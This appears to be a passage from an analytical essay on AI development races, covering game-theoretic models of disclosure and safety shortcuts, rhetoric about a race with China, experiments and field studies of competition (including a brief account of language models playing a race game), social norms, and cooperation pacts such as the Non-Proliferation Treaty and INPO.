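A higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to skipping safety work, which lowers the danger in the last two columns. Total ignorance is always the safest state in the model, but it is not always free of risk. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 1, it leaves a 50% chance of disaster, compared with 67% in both of the other cases.

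Companies know their own capabilities, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. Publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the first two rows and safer in the third, which combines low enmity with a low maximum. A team that minds losing less is harder to provoke into taking risks, so the leader can be more careful with the same lead.

The teams in this model have no false beliefs. Each correctly predicts how the others will behave, and there is only one outcome for each state of knowledge, so the races are not self-fulfilling. The added danger comes entirely from teams having accurate information about capability.

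### Close rivals and distant ones

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for a race between two states. In their version, a state whose score is higher by *L* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mL*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal. As *m* rises towards infinity, luck disappears and the results match those of the earlier model.

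Luck matters most to rivals who know they are evenly matched. With an enmity of 1, the equations give each of them a safety level of 2/*m*, or 1 if *m* is below 2.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster if rivals know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% |
| No luck | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, giving up a tenth of its safety raises a state's chance of winning by only five percentage points, which isn't worth the added risk. In the bottom row, even the smallest cut in safety is enough to win the race, so each side undercuts the other until neither has any safety left to give up.

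Disclosure therefore has two effects. States that turn out to be far apart in capability compete less, because the laggard sees little hope of overtaking and the leader can be more careful. States that turn out to be close cut their safety work to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In their main example, it is safer for each state to know both capabilities than to know only its own until *m* rises above about 6, after which it is more dangerous.

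Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if a laggard is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it first catches up with the leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical examples of both effects. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the Americans learned that they were close behind. They rushed to launch their own, failing in December and succeeding in January. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have openly stayed out of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the wide and well-known gap between those countries and the nuclear powers.

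These examples illustrate the argument but don't test it. The authors chose one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, and every case has other explanations. For instance, countries without nuclear weapons also risk sanctions or attack if they try to build them.

In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. The second version probably describes leading AI companies better, since they all test powerful models, whoever is ahead.

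Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can respond to what they see. Here, as in Gan's model, each side chooses only once, so it can use what it knows about its rival only to calculate how much safety to give up. Openness about capability should therefore help most when a race is far from over. It is most dangerous near a clear finish line, when two rivals are almost level and have no time to respond.

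Openness about conduct doesn't carry the same danger, at least in an assurance game with a careful rival. A company could publish which safety tests it ran and how long it delayed a release without showing how well its unreleased models perform. The two kinds of information overlap, because a test of whether a model could help build a weapon also measures the model's ability. Auditors can confirm that the company ran such tests while keeping some of the results confidential.

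### Talk of a race with China

Public figures' statements about a race also shape beliefs about rivals. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that describing AI development as a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race, because it can encourage developers to neglect safety and governments to neglect oversight.

The language of a race is now common in Washington. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect examples in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China.

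Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. They find that it is not openly talking or acting as if it were, and they see no sign of the secrecy and strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent judgement that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from lighter regulation. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.

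This is reasonable evidence about China's declared goals, but Rendall and colleagues restrict their claim to what China does in public. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Someone as cautious as Groves would reply that a secret project would look much the same from outside. The claim is also narrow, because Chinese companies can compete hard to sell AI products without their government trying to build a superintelligence.

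The case for racing rests partly on the safety benefits of a lead, not only on what China wants today. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a comfortable lead, the United States could use some of it to work on safety when the most dangerous stage arrived. This resembles Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that rivals who know they are far apart in capability are more careful. But states in their model start with their capabilities, while a real country has to build its lead. If it fails to pull away, it ends up in a close race, the most dangerous kind. Rendall and colleagues also object that China might attack before the United States reached its goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead for safety.

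Both sides in this dispute argue mostly about China's capability and ambition, but an assurance game depends on how China would act if it saw the United States holding back. Scott Bessent predicted that response when he said "the Chinese won't pause", and neither China's current plans nor the quality of its models can show whether he is right. A government that wanted superintelligence might still prefer a slower race to a reckless one, and a government with no such plans today might start if it thought the Americans were about to succeed.

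Rendall and colleagues fear that China, which may not be racing now, could feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Talk meant for voters or investors at home also reaches the rival, and Eric Drexler observes in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that what one side considers sensible hedging can look like aggression to the other. Tough talk reassured opponents in one equilibrium of Baliga and Sjöström's model, but only because both sides understood it as a sign that they would match each other's restraint. A rival is more likely to take a claim to be winning the way the United States took Khrushchev's boasts.

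Better evidence about each other's conduct would make such misreadings less likely. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the two countries work together on AI safety research. Each could then see how seriously the other takes the problem, without either having to reveal how close it is to superintelligence.

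## Experiments and field studies of competition and shortcuts

Historical cases rarely isolate the effect of a belief, because governments that feared a rival usually had other reasons to press ahead. Experimenters can isolate it by changing only what people expect of a rival.

This matters because temptation alone, the 9 in the prisoner's dilemma, can lead competitors to cut corners, whatever they expect their rivals to do. So when competition leads people to cut more corners, their expectations about rivals may not be the reason.

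A direct test could use the payoffs of the running example. The experimenter would tell half the participants that their rival cuts corners 20% of the time, and the other half that it does so 60% of the time. Participants in the first group can expect 6.4 from care and 5.4 from a shortcut, while those in the second can expect 3.2 from care and 4.2 from a shortcut. If expectations drive shortcuts, the second group should take many more of them. If the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival is raised from 6 to 9, a shortcut has the higher expected payoff in both groups, so the information should make no difference.

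Weaker tests are easier to run but harder to interpret. People who have already decided to cheat may say that everybody does it, so a stated expectation can be an excuse for cheating rather than its cause. People who copy a rival's last move may be punishing the rival without thinking about what the rival will do next. Adding even a scrupulous competitor gives people a reason to hurry, because they could now lose.

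### A game without temptation

Doubt about what others will do can prevent a good outcome even when nobody gains by letting the others down. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) showed this with groups of 14 to 16 people. In each round, everyone chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without consulting the others. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each point of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each point of their own effort.

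| Own effort | Lowest among the others is 7 | Lowest among the others is 4 | Lowest among the others is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

A player's best response is always to match the lowest effort among the others, so there are seven equilibria, one for each effort level. Everyone prefers the equilibrium in which all choose 7. A player who undercuts the others gets less than by matching them, so the game lacks the ordinary temptation to gain by undercutting.

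In the first round, about a third of the players chose 7, and hardly any chose 1. After each round, they learned only the lowest choice in their group. By the tenth round, the lowest choice was 1 in all seven groups, and 72% of players chose 1. When the researchers made effort free, nearly all of the players chose 7, so they did not simply prefer low numbers. Most pairs who played together repeatedly also reached 7, even when effort was costly.

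The belief threshold explains why large groups did so much worse than pairs. Suppose a player considers only 1 and 7. Compared with choosing 1, choosing 7 gains 60 cents if everyone else also chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone else chooses 1, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 50%. In a pair, this means the partner must be less than 50% likely to choose 1, but if there are 14 others who decide independently, each must be less than about 5% likely to choose it.

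A developer with several rivals faces the same vulnerability as large groups do. In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) points out that the players in these experiments were uncertain only about each other's choices. They knew the payoffs and knew that everyone else had the same ones. Crawford had concluded in an earlier paper, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991), that this uncertainty appeared to drive the results.

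This evidence comes closest to separating the effect of expectations from that of temptation. But group size changes more than the odds that someone will choose a low number. When the same two players stay paired, one can choose 7 for a few rounds to encourage the other, whereas in a group of 15 a single high choice goes unnoticed. Economists also dispute how typical the collapse is, and some think such failures are the exception even in the laboratory.

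The game also isn't a race, since its players gain nothing by beating each other, whereas a developer can gain customers by getting ahead. Adding that gain would lower the belief threshold, and a large enough gain would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

### A race between paired strangers

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, includes a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who helped develop the earlier model of short and long races, recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

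Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

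The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who tied each faced their own risk, and players who lost the race faced none.

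Domingos and Han calculate the expected payoffs for players who always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. Putting those payoffs into the belief-threshold formula shows that the three groups were playing quite different games.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe alone | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Belief threshold | Unsafe choices observed after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | None: Unsafe always pays more | 64% |
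| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 32% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 97% | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10%, the game is deadlock, and at 60% and 90% it is an assurance game. At 60%, a player should choose Unsafe if the rival seems more than 32% likely to choose Unsafe. At 90%, a player should choose Safe unless almost certain that the rival will choose Unsafe. Yet the 60% and 90% groups made practically the same number of Unsafe choices, which players' expectations of their rivals could justify only if those expectations were extreme.

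That comparison was also the main one Domingos and Han registered before collecting data. They predicted more Safe choices at 90% than at 60%, and the prediction failed. They also predicted that people's appetite for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. To measure this, they had everyone choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss for 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict behaviour in the race.

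Participants chose Unsafe less often in the 60% and 90% groups than in the 10% group, but this is weak evidence that risk matters. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference.) Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

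The table also omits the players' option to change their choice between rounds. Against someone who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, stay Safe afterwards and win by half a step with very little risk. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can copy each other's moves. The only equilibrium at 90% is then for both to start Safe and repeat the other's last move, which keeps both Safe throughout. Real players' behaviour was far from this equilibrium, and to match it, Domingos and Han have to assume in their model that people adopt more successful strategies only slightly more often than they would by chance.

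After the registered predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that people chose Unsafe more often if their rival had just done so. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 46% chance to 67%. The increase was much smaller in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, for a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds were about a third higher after a rival's Unsafe choice, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

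The effect of falling behind is less robust than the paper's title implies. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

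Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns establishes cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. The patterns also don't show that players' expectations drove their choices. A player who answers Unsafe with Unsafe may expect the rival to choose it again, but may also be retaliating. A player who has fallen behind has another reason to take risks, because they can't win the prize without catching up and the setback never applies to a loser.

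The researchers asked participants only after the race whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, and the published analysis does not use the answers. Asking before each round would have helped. Better still, the researchers could have told participants how often a rival had chosen Safe in earlier races and checked whether this changed their first move, when they had nothing to retaliate against.

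### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play this game. They ran seven versions of the models in races with two to five players.

The models showed no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could respond quite differently to the level of risk, to a rival's last move and to their own position. Adding competitors had no consistent effect.

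Before interpreting the choices, Pham and colleagues asked the models 41 questions about the rules, the state of play and the payoffs to check whether they understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate the payoff of a choice. Giving a model the correct arithmetic sometimes changed its later choices, and so did relabeling the two answers, which would give a person who understood the game no reason to choose differently.

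One part of the design comes close to changing expectations. Some prompts described the company's executive as believing that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and others as believing that they gain only at each other's expense. These beliefs concern the kind of game the firms are in, not how likely a particular rival is to cut corners. Pham and colleagues also cite research in which a language model correctly predicted an opponent's pattern of play but didn't immediately act on its prediction. Asking the model to state its prediction before acting improved its results.

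Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. Changing the labels can alter the outcome, so these races are poor evidence of how people who run companies would behave. They are more relevant to a future in which companies let AI agents make such decisions.

### Forty-five experiments on competition and morals

People's choices can also depend on details that researchers consider unimportant, so it is risky to rely on any single experiment. To find out how much the design matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to propose experiments to test whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly selected 45 of the 95 proposals and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to them.

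Across the experiments, competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by about 0.085 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person who faced competition would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who did not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The results of the 45 designs varied much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues conclude that a single design provides little evidence on the general question. This is a fairly serious limitation for the race experiment, which used one set of payoffs and whose main patterns were found only after its registered predictions had failed.

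Random assignment makes this good evidence that competition caused the average change. But competition can alter both what people stand to win and what they expect others to do, and the pooled figure doesn't separate the two. The average effect can also be small even if the effects in particular settings are large. In an assurance game, for example, a little extra suspicion can reverse a person's decision, but only if they were already close to the belief threshold.

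Participants in online experiments play for a few pounds or dollars and are not running firms, so researchers have also looked for shortcuts in real markets. Scandals such as those over Boeing's 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars involve too few decisions to compare statistically, but routine car inspections provide millions of such decisions.

### Garages that inspect their customers' cars

New York State licenses private garages to check cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. A customer whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and the garage may lose repair work worth far more than the test.

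*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car inspections at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. About 93% of the cars passed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The estimate controls for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year.

An increase of 0.09 points means a little over 1% of the cars that would have failed now pass. The first nearby competitor probably has about three times that effect, and further ones add less. Bennett and colleagues estimate that without competitors that close, at least 39,000 more inspections would have ended in failure. The worst cars produce a large share of all pollution, so the harm could be large relative to the number of cars.

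Cars may simply be in better condition where garages are plentiful. To check this, the researchers compared cases when cheating should be easier or more rewarding with cases when it should not be.

| Type of car or garage | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby garage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from model year 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | About 0 |
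| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |
| Garages open to the public | +0.09 |
| Garages that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles | −0.82 |

The best evidence of cheating comes from comparing older and newer cars. An inspector reads faults from the car's computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the computer's memory just before the test. This leaves some of the car's self-checks unfinished. The rules allow two unfinished checks in models up to 2000 but only one in later models, so the trick works better on older cars. Competition raised the pass rate only for these cars. Better maintenance could explain this only if it improved models up to 2000 but not those just after.

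Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, so a garage gains less by being lenient with them. Some garages inspect only an organisation's own vehicles, such as those of a city or a university, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rate falls by 0.8 points with each nearby competitor, although the researchers expected no effect. This is about nine times the size of the effect at public garages, where the pass rate rises instead. Competition for customers can't explain the fall, so among these 442 garages, at least, those in crowded areas must differ in some other way too.

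Bennett and colleagues accept that their results can't definitively establish causation, because garages choose where to open. The comparison between older and newer cars is still strong evidence that competition increased cheating. The researchers also suggest that firms break the rules when they expect rivals to, but the evidence for this is much weaker because they did not measure what any garage expected.

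Temptation could also explain these figures. A garage surrounded by honest competitors could attract their dissatisfied customers by being lenient, and the more competitors it had, the more customers it could take. New garages responded most strongly to competition, and Bennett and colleagues describe them as leading the race to the bottom rather than following established firms. That looks more like firms trying to win customers than defending themselves against rivals who cheat.

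Researchers would have to look at how strict neighbouring garages are, as well as how many there are, to separate the two explanations. Suppose the state closed a notoriously lenient garage and a strict one replaced it. If the garages nearby then became stricter, that would suggest they had been lenient partly because they expected their neighbour to be. If they didn't change, temptation would be the more likely explanation.

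### Scientists racing to publish

Competition in science involves less outright cheating, but it can still lead people to stop checking their work too soon. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. The scores measure how carefully the scientists worked, regardless of how important the protein is.

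Important proteins attract more competitors. Hill and Stein estimated a protein's importance by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using only facts that scientists knew before they started. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. Teams working on the more important proteins were 60% more likely to be in a race, finished more than two months sooner, and produced structures with quality scores about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

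Important proteins may also be harder to work on, which would lower the scores even without racing. Hill and Stein therefore used a comparison group of publicly funded scientists whose job was to map a wide range of proteins. These scientists published about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to worry about coming first.

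The publicly funded groups spent longer on important proteins, while the other scientists spent less time on them. Quality fell with importance in both groups, but more steeply among the scientists competing to publish. The difference suggests that competition shortened work on important proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that importance and difficulty are related in the same way for both groups.

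Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. Human origin raised the chance of a race by 3.3 percentage points, shortened projects by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. Those are large effects for such a small change in competition. Scaled up, they would mean that going from no chance of a race to certainty shortens a project by more than five years, when the average project takes less than two. Hill and Stein call this an extreme comparison, and note that recorded races are a poor measure of how much competition scientists fear. The effects may also be large because scientists hurry with human proteins for other reasons, such as their medical uses.

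Losing one of these races is seldom disastrous. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Competition can therefore lead to shortcuts even when the winner doesn't take the whole prize. Much of the lost quality can also be recovered, because other scientists later solve many of the same structures again, whereas a developer whose shortcut causes a catastrophe may not get a second attempt. Hill and Stein estimate that improving structures in this way has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

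A survey experiment with 309 structural biologists directly varied how much competition they expected. All of them imagined having promising early results. A randomly chosen half read that the chance of another team working on a very similar project was below 10%, and the rest read that it was above 90%. The first group said they would take 17 months to finish, and the second said 11.

Scientists who expected a competitor also planned slightly fewer checks. They scored 3.4% lower on a list of six precautions, including repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. The reduction was between 5% and 10% for the most substantial precautions, which were repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. Expecting a rival shortened the work by about a third but removed only a small share of the listed checks. Scientists can also do a check less thoroughly without dropping it, which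 the survey would not show.

Hill and Stein also sent the survey to researchers in other fields and received 8,237 complete responses. In every field, respondents planned to spend less time on the work when they expected competition, and in nearly all fields they also planned less checking. The responses describe what people think they would do, and fewer than one in ten invited researchers replied. But people may be reluctant to admit to careless work, so the survey could understate the loss of quality.

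Because Hill and Stein assigned the beliefs at random, this is the best evidence in the group that an expectation about rivals can make professionals hurry. But scientists told to expect a competitor may also have assumed that the project was more important, and hurried partly for that reason. In another part of the survey, scientists thought a competitor was 72% likely if their project seemed bound for a leading journal and 57% likely if it seemed suited to a less prominent one.

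The survey also varied only whether a rival existed, with no information about how careful the rival was. Even a rival who planned to spend the full 17 months could finish first by having started earlier, so a scientist would have some reason to hurry regardless of the rival's standards. To test for a self-fulfilling race, Hill and Stein could have told everyone that a rival existed and varied whether that rival was known to repeat key experiments before publishing.

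Even if scientists did respond to such information, their expectations might still not decide the outcome. In Hill and Stein's model, each scientist chooses how long to work based on how likely a rival is and how quickly that rival will finish, but there is only one equilibrium. If two scientists first expected each other to be patient, each would gain by publishing a little sooner, and they would end up hurrying as much as if they had expected each other to hurry.

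## When norms among competitors hold

The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey planned to finish much sooner when they expected a rival, but they dropped few of the checks the survey listed. This may be because scientists expect each other to repeat a key experiment and think less of a colleague who doesn't.

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a social norm exists in a group when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough of the others to follow it, and they must believe that the others think they ought to follow it too and may disapprove if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* credits Schelling with the idea that norms are clusters of self-fulfilling expectations. Expectations therefore sustain a norm of care in the same way that they sustain a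 race to cut corners, since people are careful because they expect others to be.

Habits, laws, moral rules and pledges resemble norms but differ from them. Brushing your teeth is a habit because you do it whatever your neighbours do. Laws carry formal penalties, whereas people enforce norms informally, if at all, with anything from gossip to ostracism. Someone who would keep a rule even if everyone else broke it is following a moral rule. A pledge is a statement that can help create a norm if competitors believe it and would object to a breach, but a company can sign one without changing what anyone expects.

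Bicchieri argues that people need norms when their interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a developer that cuts corners alone would lose the respect of its competitors and its own staff, and that this would lower its payoff from 9 to 6. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes the assurance game of the running example. But if nobody disapproves of a shortcut that everyone is taking, the payoff when both cut corners stays at 3, and the norm lasts only while each developer thinks its rival is less than 40% likely to break it. Bicchieri likewise argues that people who find that others are ignoring a norm go back to playing the original game selfishly.

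Competitors may also abandon a norm that others would have kept. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A developer that misjudged its rival as badly would put the chance of the rival taking a shortcut at 50% and cut corners itself.

People can also avoid a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's account of the Ik, a starving people who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to repay. A company could similarly avoid a norm about testing before release by calling its release a preview.

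### How quickly rivals must notice a breach

Competitors can keep each other careful even without disapproval if they meet repeatedly and respond to a rival's shortcuts by taking shortcuts themselves. In a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 8, 3 and 0, two developers are both careful at first. If one starts cutting corners, the other takes *L* periods to notice and then cuts corners permanently.

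The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a point that arrives one period from now. If later periods count for less at this rate, continued care is worth an average of 8 per period. A breach brings 9 until the rival notices and 3 afterwards, which averages 9(1 − δᴸ) + 3δᴸ. Care is therefore at least as good as a breach if

8 ≥ 9(1 − δᴸ) + 3δᴸ

which simplifies to δᴸ ≥ 1/6. When δ is 0.9, care can hold as long as the rival notices within 17 periods.

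Suppose the race also has a 50% chance of ending after each period. A point in the next period is worth 0.45 today, because it may never arrive, so the rival has to notice within 2 periods. If a period is three months, the limit falls from more than four years to six months.

Even within these limits, developers may not be careful, because cutting corners from the start is also an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. If each developer either cuts corners throughout or stays careful until it notices a breach, the belief threshold is (6δᴸ − 1)/(3δᴸ + 2). The table gives this threshold for several delays.

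| Periods needed to notice a breach | Threshold if the race continues (δ = 0.9) | Threshold if it may end each period (δ = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 51% |
| 2 | 87% | 8% |
| 5 | 67% | Care cannot hold |
| 10 | 36% | Care cannot hold |
| 17 | Almost 0% | Care cannot hold |

If developers quickly notice when a rival cuts corners, each can reasonably trust a rival it knows little about, because misplaced trust would put it at a disadvantage for only a period or two. Care is still possible in principle when detection is slow, but a developer then needs to be nearly certain that its rivals will also be careful.

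A developer that retaliates permanently also loses 5 points a period, so a cheat may hope that it will relent. If rivals notice a breach within one period, a much milder response is enough: a single period of mutual shortcuts. The breach gains the cheat 1 point, and the punishment then takes away 5, which is a loss of 4.5 when discounted to the time of the breach. A short punishment also does less damage when a developer has mistaken its rival's careful work for a shortcut.

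This kind of cooperation is weaker when the race has a decisive finish. If the race is likely to end soon, a developer that cheats has little future cooperation to lose, and if a shortcut wins the race outright, rivals can't retaliate. When δ is 0.9, mutual care for ever is worth 80 points in total, so a developer would break the agreement for any certain final prize worth more than that.

A known end date makes cooperation hard to sustain even without a prize. Nobody can retaliate after the last period of a prisoner's dilemma, so both developers cut corners in that period. They then have nothing to lose by cutting corners in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Disapproval works better than the threat of retaliation here. If it has reduced the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival from 9 to 6, being careful is the best response to a careful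 rival even in the last period, and the agreement needn't unravel. But losing 3 points to disapproval won't stop a developer that could win a prize of 80.

### A pact between a leader and a laggard

Some agreements between competitors can hold even when winning brings a lasting advantage, if one side is willing to give up that advantage. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states whose research may lead to a "transformative" AI that brings lasting gains to whichever gets it first and lasting losses to the other. Neither knows how many discoveries this will take. Research also causes occasional failures that harm both states.

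Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently. The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets a stream of tested technology without having to do the research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

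Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. The leader would pull further ahead each year, and once the laggard could no longer catch up, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal or start racing while it still had a chance. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

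The size of the lead can determine whether the pact is possible. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it might win, and if the leader is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win. Reducing the loser's loss from 4 points a period to 1 makes the pact impossible at any lead, since the leader has too little to fear from a race. When ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large enough lead prevents a race, sometimes without any sharing, because a laggard far behind has little reason to compete.

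The pact can also hold under some secrecy. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research without the leader seeing it, but a failure would expose the cheating. The pact can still hold if transformative AI is probably many discoveries away, or if failures are likely or damaging. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares knowledge on a fixed schedule. This works in some cases, but after an unlucky run the leader may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

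Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transferring nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Under the final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, countries without nuclear weapons would get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they were not building bombs. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

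The treaty is suggestive evidence for the model, but other things also kept countries from seeking nuclear weapons, including the protection of nuclear-armed allies. Some research that Stafford and Trager cite finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were *more* likely to pursue weapons, although signing the treaty made them less likely to start a programme. One historian they discuss denies that the treaty was such a bargain.

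The laggard's consent is the hardest part of the pact to imagine in an AI race, because the laggard must accept that the leader will reach transformative AI first. In the model, the leader then has no obligation to share anything. The model also leaves out how much safety work each side does, though Stafford and Trager expect that a leader with no competitor would feel less pressure to cut safety work.

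### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. That December, the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described it in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report.

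About 20 people spent two weeks inspecting each site every two years. A third of them were INPO's own staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry, some just for that inspection. Those borrowed for a single inspection could not come from the company under review. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and a former executive compared that recognition to winning an Academy Award.

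This arrangement produces both expectations in Bicchieri's definition. Each chief executive knows how well the others' plants are doing and that the others will hear about his or her own. INPO has also shortened the time a decline can go unnoticed. It has monitored plants between inspections since 2014, according to its chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

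Every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, and there are now 22 members. Leaving would be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer requires the companies it covers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. The oil spill commission expected the insurer to quickly consider cancelling the cover of any company that left. Plants with the best grades also pay lower premiums.

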